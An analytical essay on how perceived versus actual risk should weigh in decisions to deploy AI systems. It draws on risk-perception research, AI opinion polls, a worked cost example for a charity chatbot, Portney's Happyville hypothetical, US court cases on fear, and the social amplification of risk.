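# When perceived rather than actual risk should govern decisions about deploying AI

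## What perceived and actual risk are, and how each enters a decision to deploy

Risk analysts distinguish the harm a technology is likely to do from the harm people believe it will do. The distinction took shape in disputes over nuclear power and chemicals, where public alarm and expert estimates could differ widely. It now matters to anyone who runs an AI system, whether a charity with an advice chatbot, the volunteers behind an open source model or a large laboratory. Their deployment decisions include releasing a system to everyone or only to some users, changing its safeguards, delaying it and withdrawing it. Each of them has some estimate of how the system might harm people. Each also faces users, donors, courts and officials who may leave, sue or ban the system because of what they believe about the danger, whether or not those beliefs are right.

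How much weight people's beliefs about AI risk deserve is an open question. An institution that ignores them may miss a danger its own staff overlooked, or lose support it depends on. But if it defers to them, whoever is best at frightening people gains a say over its systems. Acting on perceived risk might therefore improve safety decisions or only make them easier to manipulate, depending largely on how the institution uses what it learns about people's perceptions.

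### Two quantities

The actual risk of a system is the probability of each harm it might do times the size of that harm, on the best evidence available. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines risk in much the same way, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) adapts that definition for chatbots and image generators.

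*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts how two international standards define risk. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety guide, defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. Suppose a charity's objectives include keeping its donors. Under ISO 31000, a donor revolt over a harmless chatbot is a risk in the same sense as a chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice. The safety definition separates the two and is more useful for deciding what to release. Direct harm is damage the system itself does, whatever anyone thinks of it, and a reaction cost is loss that comes from what people do because of the risk they perceive.

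Perceived risk is the risk that a particular group believes a system poses, so any estimate of it must specify the group. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Most of the national security professionals surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. A charity that depends on a handful of foundations needs to know what those foundations believe and what they would do about it, which it can learn little about from a national average.

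People's beliefs about a risk also don't always determine how they act. Someone can think a chatbot is dangerous and still use it every day, in which case the perceived risk is high but the reaction cost is zero. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) review 251 studies of public attitudes and complain that researchers often use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things. They also found that attitudes depend heavily on the use, with people more willing to support AI that adds to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, than AI that replaces judgement or threatens civil liberties.

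### The "actual" figure is an estimate too

Actual risk has to be estimated because nobody can observe it directly. Experts can estimate the risk of road travel from counted deaths, so they have little to argue about. But there may be no deaths to count for a new AI system, and the harms that worry people most may never have happened.

People who have studied the risks of AI can disagree enormously about their size. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and domain experts who differed about the danger from AI and had them work through their differences. The concerned participants, all of them domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction, or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong track records on other questions, put it at 0.12%. Ziosi and colleagues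 likewise describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, which they attribute to the pace of technical change. Some deployment risks are easier to estimate. A charity can find out fairly well how often its chatbot gives bad advice by testing it on a few thousand questions. But the more novel the harm, the less an estimate of "actual risk" resembles a measurement.

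A gap between public fear and an institution's own estimate may therefore mean that people are mistaken, because good evidence contradicts what they believe. Or it may mean that the evidence is consistent with a wide range of estimates, including the public's. For example, if informed estimates run from 0.12% to 20%, a layperson who says 5% has not misperceived the risk.

Uncertainty about the actual risk calls for caution even if the public is calm. Suppose an institution thinks the sceptics are probably right and gives the concerned experts one chance in ten. Its own estimate is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12%, or about 2.1%, which is more than seventeen times the sceptics' figure, because the high estimate dominates the average even when it is given little weight. Waiting may also be valuable if further tests would narrow the range and the release is hard to undo, as it is when a developer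 publishes a model's weights for anyone to copy. An institution that describes this caution as respect for public concern has misstated its reason, and may well stop being cautious when the public loses interest.

### Why lay people and experts rank dangers differently

In a classic study, *Rating the Risks* (1979), the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked four groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk: members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a civic club and a set of experts. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and the club members ranked it eighth riskiest. Compared with these lay groups, the experts thought nuclear power much less risky and surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier.

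For 25 of the 30 items, the researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths. The experts' ratings followed these estimates so closely that experts seem to have used "risk" to mean annual deaths. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately, which could mean that lay people were also estimating deaths but getting them wrong.

Part of the difference came from expectations of disaster. The researchers asked people how much worse a disastrous year would be than an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths in such a year, and over a quarter gave answers that implied 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, the main technical assessment of the time, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it each year. Prompt deaths exclude deaths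 from later cancers, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap between the public's estimates and the engineers'. Expectations of disaster played little part for most of the other hazards.

The rest had to do with the kind of danger. All four groups rated the 30 items on nine qualities, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how much they dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays, which also involve radiation, seemed more familiar, more voluntary and less dreadful. Slovic and his colleagues could predict the risk judgements of the League members and the students almost perfectly from ratings of dread and lethality and people's own guesses about deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' judgements were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. In later work Slovic grouped such qualities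 under two headings, dread and the unknown, and dread was the better predictor.

The study does not support dismissing the public's fears as imaginary. A guess of 100,000 deaths may be an error, but someone who minds an imposed danger more than a chosen one is not wrong about probabilities. He disagrees about how bad the harm is, and a count of annual deaths cannot settle that disagreement. The authors also admit that some technical figures, including those for nuclear and fossil-fuel plants, rest on uncertain inferences about processes nobody fully understands. They could find no estimate for food colouring.

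Laypeople can also underestimate risk. Li and colleagues showed 960 American participants scenarios about a fictional chatbot; the scenarios were based on real incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures in a chatbot's output, such as hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). They were often unaware of failures earlier in the process, such as a developer's careless data collection. An institution that acts only after public alarm will do little about such failures.

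### What people think of AI

The closest modern counterpart to Slovic's comparison is a German-led survey, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), published in peer-reviewed form as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 15 short scenarios each, drawn at random from a set of 71. Each scenario described something AI might do within ten years, from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat. The researchers converted all ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

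| Average rating | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The public thinks these developments are less likely than the experts do, and also riskier and less useful. It also gives risk more weight relative to benefit. When Brauner and colleagues measured how strongly each rating predicted a person's overall verdict, benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts.

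Still, the groups differ less than the headline figure suggests. The 15-point gap in perceived risk is roughly a quarter of the standard deviation within either group, so many experts are more worried than many lay people. Both groups rate the risk above zero, and both give benefit more weight than risk. On average, both also view the scenarios as a whole negatively, lay people clearly and experts slightly. The experts were hardly complacent, since they expected AI to do all this and still somewhat disliked the prospect.

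The expert column does not measure actual risk either. The risk figures come from asking how risky each development would be "for you personally", which differs greatly from probability times harm to everyone. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks and by email, most of the experts were based in Germany, and 11 of the 119 claimed only basic knowledge of AI. The survey shows that the two groups feel differently, but it can't be used to determine which group is right.

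American polls in 2026 show much more worry than enthusiasm about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys with properly random samples and found more negative than positive answers in every one. In the Pew Research Center's June survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The concerned share was 37% in 2021, according to *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026). In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% were content with the pace and 8% wanted it to be faster. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from late September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could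 threaten human survival. More respondents in that poll worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Wording affects these numbers, especially comparisons between groups. Democrats are seven points above Republicans on Pew's question and 24 points above them on YouGov's, which asks whether the risks are "very serious".

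Such figures are hard to use in a deployment decision for a more basic reason. The pollsters asked how concerned people were, which doesn't show how likely people think harm is. Someone who gives human extinction a 1% chance has good reason to be very concerned. The pollsters also asked about AI in general, whereas a charity releasing a chatbot is making a decision about one system.

### The calculation

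Put in money, or any other common unit, the worth of releasing a system is:

**net value = benefit − expected direct harm − expected reaction cost**

Each expected cost is the sum, over the things that might go wrong, of each one's probability times its size. The formula leaves out the unpleasantness of being afraid. Whether fear is itself a harm, apart from anything people do about it, is a separate dispute.

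Suppose a nonprofit has built an advice chatbot that would be worth $400,000 to its clients. After testing it, the staff estimate a 2% chance that its advice does $1 million of damage, for an expected direct harm of $20,000. They also estimate a 25% chance of a public controversy that would cost $1 million in lost donations and staff time, for an expected reaction cost of $250,000. A survey shows that the public believes the chance of harm is 30%.

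| How the nonprofit does the sum | Direct harm | Reaction cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm only | $20,000 | left out | +$380,000 |
| Reaction cost added | $20,000 | $250,000 | +$130,000 |
| Public's 30% replaces the staff's 2%, reaction cost added as well | $300,000 | $250,000 | −$150,000 |
| Chance of controversy rises to 45% | $20,000 | $450,000 | −$70,000 |

Perceived risk can enter this sum in three ways, and confusion between them accounts for many bad arguments on the subject.

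Perceived risk can add a reaction cost, as it does in the second row. Counting that cost is rational even if the donors' fear has no basis, because the money is gone if they leave. The release still goes ahead, but with a thinner margin. Some of the 25% chance of controversy covers cases where the fear was right and a real accident caused the controversy. With a 2% chance of harm, those cases account for at most two of the 25 percentage points.

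Perceived risk can also replace the harm estimate, as in the third row, but this is a mistake. The public's 30% belief makes a controversy likely, so the reaction cost already accounts for it. Including it in the harm column too counts the same fear twice and makes a worthwhile release look like a loss. It is reasonable to hold that the people who bear a risk should decide how much of it is acceptable, but that view concerns consent and how heavily to weigh a harm, and it doesn't raise the chance of harm from 2% to 30%.

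Perceived risk can also be evidence that the staff's estimate is wrong. Clients who have used a trial version, for example, may have noticed failures that the tests didn't cover. How much the nonprofit should change its estimate depends on how much more often such fears arise about systems that later do harm than about systems that don't. If they arise five times as often, the odds of harm go from 2:98 to 10:98, a probability of about 9%. Expected direct harm rises to roughly $93,000, and the net value, with the 25% chance of controversy, falls to about +$57,000. The net value would turn negative only if the fears were nearly nine times as common about harmful systems. If people would be equally afraid of any chatbot, the ratio is one and the estimate should stay at 2%. A national poll on AI should therefore barely change the estimate, but a dozen detailed complaints from clients might change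 it a lot.

In the last row of the table, the chatbot is the same but the chance of controversy has risen from 25% to 45%, and the correct calculation now favors not releasing it. The tipping point is 38%. At 45%, better engineering would not be enough to justify release, because even a chatbot with no chance of doing harm would come out at −$50,000. The nonprofit would have to make the controversy less likely or less expensive. This also means that anyone who opposes the chatbot, for good reasons or bad, can stop it by causing enough alarm, without finding any fault in it.

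## Should a mistaken fear count? The Happyville problem

If donors mistakenly fear a charity's chatbot and leave, the charity loses money. It is harder to say whether the fear itself should count, even if no donor acts on it. Economists and lawyers have argued about this for decades, often using a hypothetical case about drinking water.

In *Trouble in Happyville* (1992), the economist Paul Portney asks readers to imagine directing environmental protection in a town of 1,000 adults. A naturally occurring substance has got into the drinking water. The town's cancer rate is above average, and every resident believes the substance may be the reason. They insist on a very expensive treatment system, and the director knows that each of them is willing to pay $1,000 a year for it.

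The director has also asked the ten best risk assessors in the world to test the substance. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at doses much higher than the residents get. Several of them work for an activist group, the Campaign Against Environmental Cancer, so the result is hard to attribute to industry influence. They say that nobody could ever prove the substance harmless, but each would stake their professional reputation that it is. The director has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents are deeply sceptical of all government officials and remain unconvinced and frightened.

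Portney asks whether the annual benefits of removing the substance are $1 million, zero or something in between. He is asking only about benefits, so a director who answers $1 million should still turn down a system that costs $2 million.

In his next version, the substance comes from industrial contamination, the $1,000 figure comes from a state-of-the-art survey, and the polluter faces a lawsuit. Would someone who answered $1 million the first time support a judgment of $1 million a year in damages, when the best assessors in the world still find no evidence of harm?

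Many people will want to say yes to the clean-up and no to the damages. There are good reasons to treat the cases differently, even though it looks inconsistent to say that removing the substance is worth $1 million a year to the town but that putting it there didn't cost the town that much. In the original story the residents pay for their own mistake, whereas a judgment would make someone else pay for it. A company can answer a charge of poisoning people by showing that it poisoned nobody, but it has no such answer to a charge of frightening them. The survey is also weaker evidence than the director's certain knowledge, because people who say "$1,000" don't have to pay it, and with a lawsuit under way they might hope to receive it.

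Changing the substance from a natural one to an industrial one has the opposite effect. In "Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety" (2006), the philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues that the cause of a hazard should count as a separate variable, alongside its probability and size. Unlike a death from lightning, a death that a railway company could have prevented calls for blame, and perhaps shame. Someone who agrees may feel that a company wrongs people by putting even a harmless substance into their water without asking. That wrong could justify some payment, but the residents' fear of cancer would be an odd basis for setting the amount.

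### What the clean-up is worth

The case for $1 million is that economists measure benefits by willingness to pay almost everywhere else, without asking people to justify what they want. Nobody checks the beliefs of a shopper who pays extra for organic vegetables. The residents of Happyville would be spending their own money, and they have heard the evidence against their belief. Law & Liberty's *Can Behavioral Economics Justify the Unbound Regulator?* defends this deference by arguing that governments shouldn't distort consumers' preferences, just as they don't change election results on the theory that voters are biased.

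Portney made this view easier to hold by making the residents unanimous. If 100 of them believed the assessors, the benefit would fall only to $900,000, and a system funded through everyone's water bills would charge those 100 people for their neighbours' mistake. The view is harder to defend when people mistakenly believe they are safe. Residents of a town with arsenic in its water who were sure the water was fine would pay nothing to remove it. On this measure, removing the arsenic would be worth nothing, which few people would accept. Willingness to pay is usually good evidence of what would benefit people, but much poorer evidence when they have the facts wrong.

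The amounts that frightened people say they would pay may be a poor measure of the benefit of reducing a risk. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2020), in *The Perception and Excessive Valuation of Small, Publicized Drinking Water Risks*, surveyed people about bisphenol A in plastic bottles, and about traces of a herbicide and of prescription drugs in water. Even people who were unsure whether they were exposed offered inordinately large amounts to reduce the risk, and the researchers doubt that such answers reflect actual benefits. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* concludes that when a hazard stirs strong emotions,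 what people will pay to avoid it hardly depends on how likely it is. If that holds in Happyville, the residents might have offered about $1,000 whether the risk was large or tiny.

The obvious fix is to ask what the residents would pay if they knew the facts. They want the treatment system only to avoid cancer, and it won't help them do that. Similarly, a pharmacist who sells a useless remedy for $50 has not done the customer $50 of good, however much the customer wanted it.

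On this view the benefit is close to zero but not zero, because all ten assessors could be wrong. US agencies value a 1-in-10,000 reduction in a person's risk of death at very roughly $1,000. Suppose the residents each fear a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000, and the director thinks there is a 1% chance that they are right. The benefit is then 1% of $1 million, or $10,000 a year.

But someone has to decide what the residents would want if they knew better, and in practice it will be one of the officials they distrust. Their distrust may be reasonable, because to them Happyville looks much like Flint, Michigan, where officials insisted for about eighteen months after the water supply changed in 2014 that the water was safe, while lead was leaching into it from the pipes. In *Beneficial safety decreases*, Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz (2010) warn against calling a belief irrational merely because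 it differs from the experts' assessment, since distrust of expert authority is sometimes sound. They cite Portney and a 1998 article on imagined risks by the economist Robert Pollak.

Pollak had already made a broader case against leaving risk to the experts. In *Government Risk Regulation* (1996), he argued that scientists know too little about many risks to assess them very scientifically, so assessors rely on official conventions or professional judgement, which reflect policy preferences and cultural values as well as knowledge. In *Risk Regulation* (1997), he also questioned whether policy should ignore public fears. His argument is strong for new technologies with a short record, but weaker in Happyville, where the director knows how good the evidence is. The residents' history with officials may excuse their mistake, but it doesn't change the risk of cancer from the water.

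A third possibility is for the director to count the residents' distress, including their sleepless nights, but not the cancers they wrongly fear. In *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* (2008), the economist Johansson-Stenman treats well-being as depending on both objective and perceived risk, partly because fear is unpleasant. An earlier version of the paper, *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, assumes that policy should serve people's expected welfare rather than their preferences, and accepts that this sometimes means paternalism.

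Suppose that relief from worry, apart from any effect on health, is worth $100 a year to each resident. The benefit is then $100,000, plus the $10,000 for the chance that the assessors are wrong. This is the most defensible answer, because worry harms people even when the water is safe. It also makes the treatment system one of several possible remedies for fear, and possibly a bad one. Residents who distrust officials may also distrust the new plant, and some will take the spending as evidence that the water was unsafe.

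### Are lay fears values or mistakes?

In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's collected papers, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) distinguishes technocrats, who want regulators to follow the evidence about risk, from populists, who want them to follow what the public fears. Sunstein mostly sides with the technocrats, concluding that "what matters, most of the time, is actual risk, not perceived risk".

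He opens with a project from the late 1980s in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. The public's five greatest health worries included nuclear accidents, radioactive waste, hazardous waste dumps and industrial water pollution, none of which the experts rated "high". The public was least worried about indoor air pollution and indoor radon, which the experts did rate high. The agency noted, with some concern, that its policies and spending seemed to follow the public's worries.

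Sunstein attributes much of the gap to the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one of the studies he reviews, researchers told participants how many Americans died each year in motor vehicle accidents, about 50,000 at the time, and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. Participants overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. These are factual mistakes rather than differences in values.

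Slovic concludes instead from the same research that lay people have a "rival rationality", in which risk is more than a count of deaths. Joe Biden, then a senator, made a similar point at the 1994 Supreme Court confirmation hearings of Stephen Breyer, who had written a book criticising how the public's fears drive regulation. In the passage Sunstein quotes, Biden says Americans know that coal dust kills more people than nuclear reactions do, but still fear the reactor more. He calls it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to assume that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values. If Biden was right about what Americans knew, giving them accurate figures would not have removed their fear.

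The argument sharpened in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued that people's views of risk express their ideas of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. For example, someone who resents big industry tends to find its products dangerous, while someone who admires it tends to find them safe. Kahan and colleagues concluded that leaving risk to expert cost-benefit analysis cuts the law off from the kind of society ordinary people want. Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is a product of bounded rationality (the ordinary limits on people's ability to think things through), not an alternative to it. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews shape experts' assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's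 perceptions.

In a 2017 experiment, Kahan and other colleagues found evidence that reasoning ability doesn't always bring people closer to the facts. They gave participants a table of results from a made-up study. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were better with numbers interpreted it more accurately. When it was about gun control, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics. An official therefore can't assume that people would agree with the experts if they thought harder, which makes "what they would want if they knew the facts" difficult to estimate. But the experiment gives no reason to treat the wrong answer as a value, because misreading a table is a mistake whatever the reader's politics or motives.

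Lay judgement is also better on some questions than on others. In *What if We Thought About Risk Decisions Differently?*, the software engineer Kaplan-Moss describes advising well over 100 people on their digital security. To save time he took their worries at face value, and he was surprised that nearly all of them had identified the same threats he would have. Activists worried about surveillance, and therapists with transgender patients worried about their records systems. He can't bring himself to trust fears about vaccines in the same way. His clients knew a lot about their own lives and who might want to harm them, but such knowledge is little help in judging whether a substance causes cancer.

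Portney designed Happyville to leave out values. The substance is natural, nobody profits from it, and the residents want it gone because they are afraid of cancer. Sunstein's position is strongest in that case. In real disputes, people may object to a technology on several grounds and describe them all as dangers. One way to separate the grounds is to ask whether people would still object if the danger went away. A charity's clients might object even to a chatbot that never gave bad advice, because they want to talk to a human being. Better test results wouldn't resolve that objection, and it doesn't rest on a factual mistake.

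Kahan and colleagues concede that leaving such values out has some merit. When risk regulation is used to endorse one group's vision of society over another's, the politics can become divisive and illiberal, and expert cost-benefit analysis may protect the law from that. They want procedures that are both rational and responsive to the public, which they say are difficult to design.

### Why a paternalist might clean the water anyway

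Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, modelled the two camps as two benevolent regulators. The populist regulator maximises social welfare as judged by the citizens' pessimistic beliefs, and so may invest in a clean-up. The paternalistic regulator, who knows the water is safe, maximises welfare as judged by his own beliefs. More surprisingly, he may also invest, because he must account for how citizens respond to regulation.

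The market for bottled water suggests how this could happen. In France, bottled water costs about 100 times as much as tap water. *Modeling Quality and Price Perception in the Choice of Drinking Water* (Beaumais, 2024) analyzed 4,003 survey responses and found that people who were more likely to rate the quality of water resources as poor were less likely to drink tap water.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how avoidance could change the paternalist's mind. Suppose that treatment costs $250,000 a year and that each of Happyville's 1,000 residents spends $400 a year on bottled water because of the scare. To the paternalist, that is $400,000 a year spent on avoiding a risk that doesn't exist. If treatment brings everyone back to the tap, it saves the town $150,000 more than it costs, even though it prevents no cancers and the figure leaves out any reduction in distress. If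 fewer than 625 residents come back, treatment costs more than it saves. The French survey doesn't show how many would, since people who distrust their water may still distrust it after a clean-up. Now suppose the director could instead spend $20,000 on tests by a laboratory that the residents choose themselves. If that won back only half of them, it would save $180,000 net, more than treatment would save even if everyone came back.

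The paternalist in this example has counted the harm caused by people's reactions, as the net-value calculation requires, without deferring to anyone's false belief. For the same reason, a hospital might sensibly withdraw a sound diagnostic AI if frightened patients were missing appointments to avoid it.

Complacency can matter as much as panic. *Regulating an agent with different beliefs*, an earlier paper on the same problem, finds that the best policy adjustment often depends on how far people's beliefs are from the regulator's, not on whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk.

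People can also undo a safety measure by taking less care. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz review evidence that drivers of cars with antilock brakes go faster, follow more closely, and have no fewer accidents per hour on the road. They also report that fatal accidental poisonings of children rose after the US Food and Drug Administration required "child-proof" caps in 1972. By one estimate, the rule led to 3,500 extra poisonings of young children a year from painkillers. They point out that Salanié and Treich's model leaves out this behaviour. The omission hardly matters in Happyville, where the water is harmless, but it matters much more when a visible safeguard reassures people about a real danger.

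### Fear in court

Courts have had to decide questions like Portney's. They have been fairly willing to count money lost because of other people's fear, less willing to count the fear itself, and unwilling to accept fear as an excuse for discrimination.

In *Criscuola v. Power Authority* (1993), New York landowners sought compensation after the state took rights over part of their land for a high-voltage power line. They argued that the rest of the land had lost value because buyers feared that such lines cause cancer. The lower courts wanted proof that this fear was reasonable. New York's highest court held that the fear didn't have to be reasonable, because a buyer who is wrong about cancer still pays less. The landowners still had to prove that the market value had fallen, but they didn't have to be afraid themselves, since their loss was purely a reaction cost.

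The US Supreme Court considered psychological distress in *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had damaged one of the plant's two reactors, and the owner wanted to restart the other. A residents' group argued that the restart would do severe psychological harm to people living nearby, and that federal environmental law required the regulator to consider it. The justices unanimously disagreed. They accepted that health includes psychological health, but held that the statute covered only effects closely connected to a change in the physical environment, whereas this distress came from the risk of an accident. They also doubted that agencies could tell genuine psychological harm from disagreement with nuclear policy. The ruling interprets a single statute, but that doubt applies to anyone who takes distress into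 account, because a system's opponents have more reason to report distress when it counts for more.

The California case *Potter v. Firestone* (1993) closely resembled the lawsuit in Happyville. Toxic waste had contaminated the wells of people living near a landfill, and they sued over their fear of cancer. The state's supreme court held that people in their position could normally recover damages for such fear only if reliable medical or scientific opinion confirmed that they would more likely than not develop the disease. The residents of Happyville would fall far short of that standard. The court set a less demanding test where the defendant had acted with malice, fraud or oppression, which fits Wolff's view that blame matters.

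Gene Arline taught elementary school in Nassau County, Florida, until the school board dismissed her in 1979 after her third relapse of tuberculosis in two years. In *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), the Supreme Court held that federal law against disability discrimination protected people with contagious diseases, and that other people's fear of infection alone did not justify removing them. Courts had to estimate the actual risk, using reasonable medical judgement about how the disease spreads, how long the person stays infectious, how severe the harm could be and how probable transmission is.

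In *Bragdon v. Abbott* (1998), Randon Bragdon, a Maine dentist, had refused to fill a cavity for Sidney Abbott, who had HIV, at his office. The Court held that his sincere belief in the danger would not protect him from liability unless objective medical evidence supported it.

### When a price is also an exclusion

Together, these cases suggest that fear may count in setting a price but may not justify denying someone equal treatment. This principle is a good start, but both parts need to be more precise.

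Courts do not always compensate people for losses caused by public fear. In *Adkins v. Thomas Solvent* (1992), Michigan homeowners sued companies that had contaminated groundwater nearby. The contamination never reached their land, but they said that public concern about it had made their houses worth less. The state's supreme court rejected the claim. The loss was much like the one in *Criscuola*, so its size can't explain the different results. In *Criscuola*, the power authority already owed the owners compensation for taking rights over their land, and buyers' fear affected only the amount. In *Adkins*, other people's fear would have been the whole basis of the claim. So fear can help determine how much somebody owes, but it isn't enough to make them owe anything. This suggests an answer to Portney's second question. If the company wronged the residents by putting something into their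 water, it owes them something for that, but their fear of cancer does not by itself entitle them to $1 million a year.

A price can also be a form of unequal treatment. Bragdon had offered to fill Abbott's cavity in a hospital, but only if she paid for the use of its facilities, a charge that arose from his fear.

The same problem arises with neighbours. In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city had refused a permit for a group home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities, partly because nearby property owners were afraid of them. The Supreme Court held that such fears were not a legitimate basis for the refusal. Suppose the city had instead allowed the home but charged it $200,000 because 20 neighbouring houses had each lost $10,000 in value. The losses might have been real, but the charge could have kept the residents out as effectively as the refusal did.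 A better version of the principle is that fear may affect how much someone owes, as long as the people who are feared don't have to pay.

This principle lets institutions act on actual risk. If Arline had posed a significant risk of infecting her pupils, the board could have kept her out of the classroom. The principle also allows a lot of discretion in decisions about AI systems, which are products, not people. A charity that withdraws a harmless chatbot from everyone because of a groundless scare may be making a mistake, but it isn't discriminating against anybody. The principle matters more when a charity releases a system to only some people. Suppose donors dislike the idea of a chatbot advising people with criminal records, but tests show that it is no more dangerous with those clients than with others. If the donors threaten to leave, the charity should count the loss when deciding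 whether it can afford to run the chatbot at all, but it should not turn those clients away to avoid the loss.

If the donors do leave and the service closes, every client loses it, including those the principle was meant to protect. But a charity that will exclude people whenever enough money is at stake encourages donors to threaten to leave. Donors have much less to gain from the threat if they know that neither this charity nor others will give in.

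## Reputation: when others' reactions are a cost of their own

An institution's reputation is what people expect of it, based on what they have seen and heard of its conduct. When that reputation suffers, users, donors and staff can leave, and officials can withdraw permission to operate. These reactions can do far more damage than the direct harm that set them off. The radiation released at Three Mile Island probably killed nobody, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and brought the whole nuclear industry stricter regulation and more public opposition.

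### From an incident to a loss

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, used that accident to explain more generally how events that experts consider minor can have such large effects. Most people learn of an event, such as an accident or the discovery of a leak, second-hand from "amplification stations": scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station selects some of the information, interprets it, attaches values to it and passes on a changed version. People then act on what they hear, perhaps by avoiding a product or demanding new rules. Their actions cut sales or raise insurance costs, and news of those losses can start another round.

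Suppose a charity's chatbot gives one client a dangerous answer. The client posts a screenshot, and a journalist finds two similar answers and writes about all three without mentioning that the chatbot has held 50,000 conversations. A foundation reads the article and suspends its grant while it investigates. Other donors assume the foundation knows something they don't and treat the suspension as further evidence against the charity, but the foundation was reacting only to the three answers in the article.

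Kasperson and his colleagues identify several things that make people react more strongly to a risk. Heavy coverage can do this even when it is balanced, because reassurance rarely cancels out a frightening message. Public disagreement among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic reports also strengthen the reaction. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor frightened people around the world. Where people already fear a risk, rumours among friends and colleagues can have some of the same effect.

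People also react to what an event seems to reveal. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little wider alarm, because people understand how trains fail. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may lead people to think that nobody is in control and that worse will follow. That inference is often reasonable. For example, people can learn more about how carefully a developer tested a new chatbot from one bizarre answer than they can learn about cars from one more crash.

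The reaction can even raise the actual risk. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although startup and shutdown are by far the riskiest stages of operation. The same process can also lead people to pay too little attention to a serious hazard, and Kasperson and his colleagues give smoking as an example.

This account explains scandals afterwards better than it predicts them. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a review of later research, reports the complaint that nobody can test the framework. The review also describes a study of the US opioid crisis that found the framework useful for organising the history but unable to show whether society's response was appropriate. A charity can use the framework to list who might react to a failure and who would hear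 about it from whom. To estimate the probability of a controversy, the charity will need other evidence, such as how often similar organisations have had one.

### When one firm's failure costs the rest

In the late 1980s, Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Kasperson and his colleagues write that rival French cheesemakers were delighted until worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of producer. Shoppers who couldn't tell safe cheese from contaminated cheese avoided all of it.

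Firms share a reputation when outsiders can't easily judge them separately. US nuclear operators concluded after Three Mile Island that they were in this position, and in 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", and Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the industry's transformation, takes its title from that remark.

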